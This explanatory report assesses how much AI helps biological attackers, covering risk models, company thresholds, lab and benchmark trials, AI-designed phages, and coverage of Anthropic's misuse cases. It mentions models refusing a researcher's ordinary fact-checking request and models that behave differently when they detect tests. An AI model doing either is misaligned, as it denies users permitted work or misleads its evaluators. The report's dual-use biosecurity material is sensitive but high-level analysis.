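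The table also shows a change in the likely attackers. Today, about three-quarters of the risk comes from biologists with doctorates, while in the AI scenario about three-fifths comes from people with other science or engineering degrees.

In the AI scenario, a science graduate who tries to cause an epidemic has about a 0.6% chance of succeeding (11% × 26% × 20%), close to the highest rate in the invented calculation. But Righetti expects only 0.06 such people per million to try each year, compared with one per million in the invented calculation. The 0.06 already assumes that some people are more willing to try because AI improves their chances. Without that increase, the central estimates give a risk of about 0.7% a year instead of 1%.

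Righetti thinks biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely as other science graduates to try to cause an epidemic, because they know more about the option and have a better chance of success. Amodei thinks highly trained people are less likely than others to want mass death. Both could be right, since many people who want to do something never try because they expect to fail. But AI might remove that reason. If everyone in the AI scenario tried as often as the biologists do, the risk would be about 7% a year.

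Evidence about how many people would try to cause an epidemic is poor. Past cases of terrorists pursuing biological and similar weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. A comparison with assassination attempts on US presidents suggests 0.1 per million people, and some forecasters gave figures so high that Righetti suspects they misread the question. Public records also miss a lot. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Laboratory trials can't show how many people would try, because the volunteers don't intend to harm anyone.

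Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting events, reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimates were a little lower, at 0.1% a year today and 0.6% in the AI scenario, but some reviewers' ranges didn't overlap. The reviewers had read a draft of the study first, so their estimates aren't fully independent of it.

Righetti also expresses the risk as expected deaths, about 2,000 a year today and 14,000 in the AI scenario. These figures are averages. In most years nobody would die, but there is a very small chance of an epidemic that kills millions. If AI or other technology also helped attackers find a new virus comparable to the one that caused COVID-19, expected deaths would rise to about 52,000 a year.

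Righetti thinks today's risk is much smaller than other public health priorities, and that the AI scenario would call for targeted safeguards without overreaction. The figures leave out state programmes, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax, so they don't measure the whole risk from AI-enabled biological misuse.

### How companies rate their models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their models for dangerous biological abilities and compare the results with thresholds they set themselves. The table gives OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions of these thresholds as of 2025.

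| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon |
| OpenAI | High: could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat | Critical: could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without people |
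| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: could help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | No separate level |

Anthropic and OpenAI answer two of the four questions similarly. Their lower thresholds cover beginners and known agents, and their higher ones cover expert-level work on new agents. All three companies include both chemical and biological weapons, so a model could reach a threshold by helping with a poison that could never start an epidemic.

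Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, whose safety report came out in September 2026, as having reached CB-1. It gave Claude Mythos 5.1 the same rating that month and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2. In June, Anthropic had described the same judgement about Claude Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for new weapons, so ratings from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

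In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the company's account of an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model, some of them on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

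Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but wants to know what score would have changed it. He also doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

Anthropic sells this model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research have to apply. The rating describes the underlying model's abilities, not what a stranger with a Fable account could get from it. In February, Anthropic already considered its best model's knowledge of biology good enough to need extra protection, but it could still say the risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible", partly because of safeguards.

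OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025. That December it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm, and applied the High safeguards without definite evidence that the model had reached the threshold. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's own threshold. Both companies have released stronger models since.

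Righetti's AI scenario requires a measured gain of ten percentage points in a laboratory trial. Companies can rate a model CB-1 or High just because they can't rule out that it has passed the threshold, so a rating doesn't mean that the scenario has happened. If it did happen, Righetti thinks it would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

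Companies also have a financial interest in the ratings, since a higher rating can mean more expensive safeguards. Amodei says the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He worries that competitors could save money by dropping theirs. An outside critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments.

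*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* proposes adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which obstacles a model helps people overcome. Anthropic had introduced protections against new weapons for Mythos 5, although it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. Published warning levels would let outsiders know in advance what kind of result should lead to such protections.

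## What experiments show about AI's help

Experiments on AI and biology seem to contradict each other, largely because they test different people on different tasks. The table sorts the main kinds of experiment by the four questions about uplift.

| Kind of evidence | Who gets the help | Which agent | Which AI | Which stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Novices | A harmless virus, standing in for a known dangerous one | Chatbots | Production |
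| Computer-based trial | Novices | Mostly known agents | Chatbots | Planning and design |
| Exam-style test | Nobody, since the model answers alone | Mostly known agents | Chatbots | Solving laboratory problems on paper |
| Expert trial | Trained biologists | Known agents and, more recently, new ones | Chatbots | Planning |
| Virus-design experiment | Specialists with a good laboratory | New versions of viruses that infect bacteria | Design tools | Design, with people doing the production |

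None of them tests whether anyone could release an agent, for obvious reasons.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Luca Righetti, who built GovAI's model of lone attackers, was a senior author of the paper.

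Each participant worked alone on five tasks, in four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together they imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus in the trial was a harmless kind that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

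Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

From the same counts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to about seven points better. In Righetti's AI scenario, science graduates gain ten points, which is above that range. The trial is therefore some evidence that mid-2025 models had not brought about that scenario, though most participants were still students and the scenario concerns a flu virus.

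On individual tasks, the AI group usually did a little better. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would appear by chance about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard for significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 63%, a difference that meets the standard. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on many outcomes, and with enough comparisons a few will look significant by chance.

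After seeing these results, the researchers combined the tasks in a single statistical model, which estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, calls the overall pattern a positive trend. That seems fair, but 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead.

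The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its planners expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and a panel of experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

It also left out work that a real attempt would require. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, and the researchers had simplified the DNA assembly. AI might help with some of this work, but a novice who can't complete the tasks in a fully equipped laboratory would probably do worse in a garage.

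### Why the AI didn't help more

Tacit knowledge is part of the explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn how to handle a flask by watching someone do it. Around 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group, which did not use AI, became more convinced that it would have helped.

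Some results point the other way, however. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. DNA assembly needs less manual skill and more planning, yet the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group ordered its first supplies sooner, but because of these errors it was no better at ordering the right ones.

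Why the novices failed matters for predicting what newer models can do. Better chatbots might help if the problem was bad advice, but may not help much if the novices lacked manual skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found frequent errors in the advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those in the trial.

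So the trial probably understates how much current models could help, but it is unclear by how much, because Rodriguez and colleagues measured the advice, not what novices did with it. Better advice helps only someone who asks the right question and can carry out the answer. Chan and colleagues cite another analysis that makes a stronger claim: people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier, and current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. This claim is also about the guidance models give, not what novices do with it.

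Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the models of late 2026. The newest model in the 2025 trial, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in the trial's last week and is now more than 15 months old. Earlier hands-on studies were much smaller, with ten people or fewer. Some recent evidence suggests that laboratory work remains a bottleneck even for professionals. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report in which Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

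### Novices at a computer

The results are very different when novices work only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some with AI and some with only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight sets also had results from experts who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI did better than those experts on three.

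The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which the laboratory participants could also use. The age of the models therefore can't explain why one trial found a large benefit and the other did not. The difference is probably due to the kind of task.

The study has weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a science background, did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds, did the longer programming problems, usually one each. Some participants found the questions from two of the tests online. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and some might have done better with more time. Still, a fourfold difference is hard to explain by these problems alone.

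The models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help, which is perhaps the strangest result. Some novices must have ignored good answers or asked poor questions. This probably won't remain a safeguard, because people get better at using tools, and an AI agent that does more of the work gives its user fewer chances to interfere.

In *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, compares the two trials. He thinks AI is removing the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. He worries that a novice who lacks the manual skill to run an experiment could design it with AI and pay trained staff or a robotic laboratory to carry it out. Neither trial tested this case.

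AI and robots can already do some laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, and the robot assembled DNA correctly. Another system used AI and a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do. But Transformer reported in early 2026 that many bioengineering tasks were still too complex to automate fully. Companies that run experiments for customers can also check who those customers are and what they want to make, as DNA suppliers can.

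### Better than the virologists

Most headlines about AI outperforming virologists are based on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio introduced in the spring of 2025. Its questions are about experiments that have gone wrong and what to do next. Virologists who could use the internet but not AI got 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities right. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right and outscored 94% of the virologists.

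Those scores sound low partly because the grading is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one and no others. A random guesser would have a one in 16 chance of being right with four statements and about a one in 1,000 chance with ten, so the virologists' 22% reflects real knowledge.

SecureBio had designed the test to measure practical know-how, so its staff were surprised by o3's score. Jasper Götting suggested to the publication Transformer that people may call this knowledge "tacit" because they can't hold all the separate pieces in their heads without years of experience, whereas a model can. If that is right, the term "tacit knowledge" has covered both many scattered facts about what tends to go wrong, which AI can supply, and manual skill, which an exam can't measure.

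In a post for the evaluation group METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's organisers says they ran the trial because scores like o3's left it unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. Novices mostly could not do this with the mid-2025 models.

OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since then, and many of the older tests are now too easy for current models. According to Transformer, models were already close to perfect on two common multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge in 2023. Once most models score near the top, a test can't distinguish between them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, an August 2026 RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues, found that many test questions no longer give useful information for this reason. The recent gains are mostly on hard questions, which researchers think are more relevant to real risks.

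Developers are also writing tests that more closely resemble daily laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a set of 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw results, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the models still fall short in some areas. Help with tasks like these could have been more useful to a novice in the 2025 trial whose cells were dying than a model's slightly higher score on a virology exam.

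There is a large gap between what any of these tests measures and an estimate of real-world danger. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the research on this gap by Turner, who has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years. A high score shows that a model can give good answers to questions an expert has written. An attacker would have to think of the questions and notice the wrong answers, even before starting any laboratory work.

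Test scores can also understate a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them. A model that refuses to answer may score zero even though it has the information, and someone might later find a way around the refusal.

The evidence on refusals is mixed. Almost 90% of the participants in the computer-based trial reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. By contrast, when Turner, a biosecurity researcher, asked a group of Claude agents to check the facts in his review in 2026, he met refusals from nearly every model he tried and ended up proofreading it himself. Neither result settles how well current safeguards work, including whether they would stop a patient attacker.

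### Trials with experts

Experts can ask better questions than novices and are more likely to spot a bad answer, but early trials found little benefit for anyone. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, in which GPT-4 improved the accuracy of answers about making biological threats slightly at most, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, teams that used language models wrote attack plans no more viable than those of teams without them.

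Anthropic has reported larger effects with later models. In its 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virus-reconstruction task with the model as with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of 33 people for Claude Mythos Preview, the average score was 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. None of the plans was fully viable.

The average of 0.64 is a score for written plans, not a 64% chance of making a virus. A plan with one fatal mistake may earn most of the marks and still fail. Anthropic also chose the tasks and the marking scheme. The company deserves credit for publishing results that make its own products look more dangerous, but independent trials would be more convincing.

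None of these trials had biologists do the laboratory work with and without AI. This gap matters because Chan and colleagues think people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices. They describe a system, CRISPR-GPT, that helped junior researchers plan gene-editing experiments, which the researchers then carried out successfully. In Righetti's AI scenario, most of the risk comes from people with science or engineering degrees. There is the least direct evidence about this group, because the laboratory trial mostly tested undergraduates and the expert trials mostly tested people with doctorates.

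### Sixteen viruses that infect bacteria

In the best-known experiment with biological design tools, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre, used two AI models, Evo and Evo 2, to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The experiment had nothing to do with human disease. King and colleagues first reported the work in September 2025, and the journal Science published it in August 2026.

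The Evo models train on enormous numbers of genetic sequences and learn to predict the next letter, roughly as chatbots learn from text. The team started with ΦX174, a small natural phage with a genome of only about 5,400 letters. According to Stewart's *Novel Viruses Designed by Artificial Intelligence*, Evo produced 700,000 new versions. The scientists picked about 300 of the most promising, had the DNA made and put it into bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked.

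That is about 5% of the designs the researchers made, or one in 44,000 of the designs the model wrote, though some of the untested ones might have worked too. The model wrote each genome in a single pass. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Brian Hie, one of the researchers, said of this step, "We didn't add anything." People still chose the starting virus and decided which designs to make.

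The successful phages infect *E. coli* bacteria and can't infect people. According to an extract in The Spectator Australia, they quickly overcame bacterial resistance, which could help doctors treat infections that evolve to escape other treatments.

The phages are more than 90% similar to known phages, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* A phage that is 95% similar to its closest relative would still differ from it at around 270 places in a genome of this length. That many random changes would usually destroy a virus, so the models have learned something about which changes a phage can survive. But Chan and colleagues cite other research in which Evo 2 produced working phages only within a narrow range around known ones, and they report that nobody has published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the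 laboratory.

Repeating the experiment with a dangerous human virus would be much harder. Phages grow quickly in bacteria, so a laboratory can test hundreds of designs cheaply. No comparable test can show whether a virus would spread between people, and even experiments on ferrets give only an approximate answer. Many human viruses also have larger genomes, and they have to survive the human immune system. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect people from its training data, although other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability. Scientists will need more experiments to find out whether Evo does as well with other groups of viruses, according to The New York Times (2026).

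The phage experiment shows that a design tool can help specialists design new versions of a known virus. The specialists produced the viruses themselves, and the experiment doesn't show that AI can help a novice.

### How the press reported the phages

Some of the coverage was alarming. Soon after the first report, the website Futurism published Landymore's article *Experts Alarmed That AI Is Now Producing Functional Viruses*. *AI can now create viruses from scratch*, an Earth.com article that the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted, went further, describing AI in the rest of its headline as "one step away from the perfect biological weapon".

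The Earth.com article explains that the viruses infect bacteria and not people, but a reader who saw only the headline would not learn this. "From scratch" is misleading because the designs began with a natural phage and stayed more than 90% similar to known ones. "One step away" is more misleading, because Chan and colleagues list many separate achievements, from predicting a protein's structure to designing a protein, a gene and a genome, then making a living thing that works, and finally making one that is dangerous. A weapon would also have to spread, survive outside the laboratory and get past medical treatments.

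The coverage in August 2026 was generally more careful. Scientific American said the viruses were not "Frankenstein's monsters", but also asked whether AI might one day make viruses deadlier than natural ones. The New York Times reported the hope of better gene therapies and the worry that someone might ask such a model for a more lethal flu virus.

In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Guerra (2026) argues for building layers of defence before it is certain that AI can help make weapons. This is a reasonable lesson to draw from the phages. AI went from designing single proteins to designing a small working genome in a few years, and governments need time to set up DNA screening. But the experiment is a warning about where the technology is heading, and a reader could accept it and still think that design tools pose little danger now.

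### How deadly could a designed virus be?

People who agree on what AI can do now may still disagree about the worst it could ever do. Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses on computers and develops AI for designing proteins, thinks nature limits how much harm AI could do. He was replying to the economist Noah Smith's *Here’s how we’re all going to die* (2026), which imagines a teenager using AI to order deadly viruses. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, a post by an admirer, quotes Wilke's reply at length.

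Wilke accepts that someone may eventually use AI to kill hundreds or even a few thousand people with a biological agent, but he is confident that an attack killing millions is not a worry for at least a few decades. His main argument is that there is a trade-off between how lethal a virus is and how easily it spreads. The common H3N2 flu attaches to cells high in the airways, so people pass it on easily and most recover. H5N1 bird flu attaches to cells deep in the lungs, where it does more damage but gets out less easily. Wilke sees no reason to think AI could combine the lethality of one with the contagiousness of the other.

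Wilke adds that the most harmful virus would not be the deadliest. COVID-19 killed many millions partly because most cases were mild enough to ignore and people spread it before they felt ill. He calls it "near perfect as a pandemic supervirus" and doubts that a designed virus could do more damage.

The trade-off is real in many diseases, but it is a tendency and not a law. How far a virus spreads depends on the number of people each patient infects:

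*people infected by each patient = people infected per day × days spent infecting others*

Lethality reduces the average number of people each patient infects only if it shortens the infectious period or makes the patient meet fewer people. In an invented example, each patient infects one person every two days for six days, and so infects three people. If the virus kills half the patients on the third day, the average falls to 2.25. If it kills them on the twentieth day, the average is still three, because they have already passed the virus on.

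Some very deadly diseases have still spread widely. Before there were treatments, HIV killed almost everyone it infected, but it took about ten years to do so and spread around the world in the meantime. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected and still passed easily from person to person. Transformer cites an estimate that it killed between five and eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 alone.

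Nature has produced worse pandemics than COVID-19. The 1918 flu killed perhaps 50 million people out of 1.8 billion, or about one in 36, while COVID-19 killed perhaps 20 million out of eight billion, or about one in 400. Better medicine explains some of the difference, but the 1918 virus was also far deadlier than most flu viruses, even though it spread in much the same way.

The trade-off also takes time to have an effect. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become common, because infected rabbits that lived longer spread the virus for longer. Biologists often use this case to show that evolution favours milder strains, but those strains spread too late to help the rabbits that died in the first wave.

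The argument also doesn't apply to every agent. Anthrax can be very lethal but rarely spreads between people, so it has little contagiousness to lose. Mirror bacteria, if anyone made them, might grow in soil or water without a host.

All of this weakens the claim that biology imposes a ceiling near COVID-19. It does much less to weaken Wilke's other argument, that nobody knows how to design such a virus and AI can't find out without long and expensive experiments. The examples above came from nature, after a great deal of trial and error. A model can learn which changes a phage tolerates because it has millions of examples, but it has very few examples of viruses that became both deadlier and more contagious in people. Public health measures also support Wilke's position, because people take more care to avoid a disease that is obviously killing their neighbours. This caution helped officials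 stop SARS in 2003.

Kaelber thinks Wilke's position encourages complacency (Kaelber 2026, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*). He is a structural virologist at Rutgers University who works on virus design (Kaelber and Wiley 2026, *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses*). He agrees that AI can't invent a virus from nothing and that nobody can manufacture one without laboratory supplies. But he says AI tools already let moderately skilled people change existing viruses, for example to make them infect humans or resist drugs.

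As evidence, he says that the share of working designs for proteins meant to attach to a chosen target rose from about one in 1,000 in 2022 to about half in 2025. One person could not make meaningful progress in a year at the old rate, but a small team can at the new one. He also describes a biotechnology company that used AI to redesign the coat of a harmless virus so that it could carry DNA into the brains of mice, as a possible treatment for brain diseases. Someone might use a similar approach to change which organ or species a dangerous virus attacks.

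This is good evidence that design is getting cheaper, but weaker evidence about what moderately skilled people could do. The company had experienced staff, months to work and the means to test on animals, and Kaelber thinks the animal testing was probably among the most expensive parts. A protein that attaches to its target is also much simpler than a virus that spreads. A trial would test his claim more directly if it gave design tools to people with biology degrees and asked them to improve a harmless virus.

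The two biologists agree more than their titles suggest. Neither expects AI to end civilisation with a virus, but both accept that an attack could do real harm. They differ most about attacks that would kill more than a few thousand people without ending civilisation. Kaelber sees a growing risk of these, while Wilke sees little to worry about for decades. Their advice on defences is similar. Wilke wants disease surveillance, vaccination, research on antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air, and Kaelber says the cornerstone of defence is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

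## Claims that change meaning midway

An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses but its conclusion follows only if the word has the same sense throughout. One example is the argument that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. The conclusion is false, since crows have dark feathers, and it doesn't follow because "light" refers to weight in the first premise and colour in the second.

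Arguments about AI and biology can fail in the same way, but the failure is harder to notice because the meanings of "biosecurity" are much closer together than weight and colour. Here is an invented example:

1. Biosecurity failures have killed millions of people.
2. AI threatens biosecurity.
3. So AI could kill millions of people.

To test an argument like this, replace the word with its exact meaning at each step and see whether the conclusion still follows. The first premise is true only in the broad sense, because the outbreaks that killed millions were natural or, at most, accidental. In the second premise, the speaker probably has deliberate misuse in mind. The argument then reads:

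1. Natural and accidental outbreaks have killed millions of people.
2. AI may help someone cause an outbreak on purpose.
3. So AI could kill millions of people.

The conclusion no longer follows without another premise, for instance that a deliberate outbreak could be as bad as the worst natural ones. That premise may well be true, but someone has to argue for it. An argument that fails the test has a gap, though its conclusion may still be true.

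A text can also use "biosecurity" in several senses without causing confusion. For example, a government newsletter might cover fire ants on one page and DNA orders on the next, which is a problem only if it bases a conclusion about one on the other.

The word "AI" can also change meaning midway. AI has designed working viruses that infect bacteria, and anyone can use AI, but it doesn't follow that anyone can design a virus, because the first "AI" is a biological design tool in an expert laboratory and the second is a chatbot. David Manheim told Transformer that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." Specialists know about the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting in Washington where people from both fields discussed how each defines and assesses risk.

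### Anthropic's five cases

*Detecting and Countering Misuse of AI*, a 154-page report Anthropic published on September 10, 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence of this kind. The report also covers scams, propaganda and conventional weapons.

| Who was involved | What they were researching | What help Claude gave |
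|---|---|---|
| Virologists planning work at a military research institute | Changes to chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry, affecting how it spreads and evades immunity | Anthropic's filters blocked help with a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| A researcher with credible institutional ties | How bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the airways | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, from Anthropic's weakest models |
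| An applicant for a grant at a state-associated laboratory | How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, disable an immune defence | A complete draft of the grant application in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Animal venoms, as a source of painkillers and antidepressants | Help with building a catalogue of toxins and software to improve on them |
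| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigned toxins, mostly for medical purposes, and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus | Help with several projects and with progress reports, which the researcher wanted kept vague |

Anthropic calls these people "working scientists" and says, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. They had all used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and the company banned their accounts.

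Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that states of concern have significant dual-use research programmes whose scientists routinely evade the company's controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It also looked at 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

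"Misuse" has two meanings here. The scientists misused Claude by breaking the rules about who may use it, and Anthropic has good evidence of that. The company leaves open the question of whether they misused biology. But all five cases appear under a heading about "biological misuse", so a reader who skims could easily think Anthropic had answered it.

Gregory Koblentz, the biodefence scholar who defends the broad definition of biosecurity, told the physician Céline Gounder that work on these pathogens "is not suspicious on its own", because all of them already make people ill somewhere in the world (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The US military also pays for research on infectious diseases, because its troops catch them. Koblentz thinks the scientists' efforts to get access could indicate a secret programme, or just a wish to use the best tools for their careers. To tell which, he would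 want to know about their publications, funding and institutions, and what else their country was doing.

Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read Anthropic's report before its release, was much less cautious. In Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He also said that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons and that the United States should deny their researchers access to the most capable models.

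Weber's description fails the test if it relies only on what Anthropic published. A scientist paid by a state that has a weapons programme isn't necessarily a weapons developer. His recommendation is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on what these five users intended. If a company can't tell vaccine research from weapons research, it may be reasonable to limit access to people it can check. Anthropic similarly wants to offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to trusted users.

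A scientist could also truthfully deny any wish to cause harm and still be helping to make a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. So readers should not take the phrase "working scientists" as complete reassurance, or as a reason to assume the worst.

Some of the danger also comes from accidents rather than misuse. Anthropic notes that the bird flu research could lead to a damaging laboratory accident. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told Axios (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026) that he worries most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program". Jha's phrase passes the test because it distinguishes the deliberate part from the accidental one.

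### Scientists, not lone novices

The cases don't fit the usual argument about AI and epidemics, in which a person who wants to kill lacks the skill and gets it from a chatbot. The people in these cases already had the skill, and nobody has shown that they wanted to kill. Two of the five cases mostly involved toxins, which can't start an epidemic.

The cases add evidence about how AI might help experts, but they don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without Claude. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got limited help, far less than a stronger model could have given, but gave no similar estimate for the other four. Drafting a grant application in an hour might save a scientist weeks of writing, but the scientist would still have to grow the virus, and a good scientist could have written the application without AI.

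The difference between novices and experts also affects which safeguards work. Anthropic says it designed its filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Those filters hardly interfered with the venom and toxin projects, because the company doesn't want to block research that might lead to new medicines. Someone who responded to the five cases by demanding better filters against novices would be addressing a different problem.

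### From "could support" to "build"

Some news outlets dropped Anthropic's qualifications and treated the researchers' intent as known, although Anthropic had left that question open. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". The technology site HotHardware made the same claim in its headline, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026), at least mentioned scientists, but it also assumed their purpose. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) was worse because it attributed the claim to Anthropic.

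All four headlines fail the test. Replacing "develop biological weapons" with what Anthropic described gives something like "scientists used Claude to plan and write up research that someone could also use to make weapons". That claim is still worth reporting, but it would also describe a good deal of ordinary research on dangerous pathogens.

Other outlets kept the uncertainty. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the misuse "could have supported biological weapons". The story's first sentence mentions "bad actors", but it also covers cyberattacks and surveillance. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) refers to "possible biological weapons development". The New York Times headline also keeps the uncertainty, though Volz's first sentence calls the cases "potential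 plots", which implies that someone intended harm. Later in the story, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calls the situation "incredibly nuanced" and admits that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

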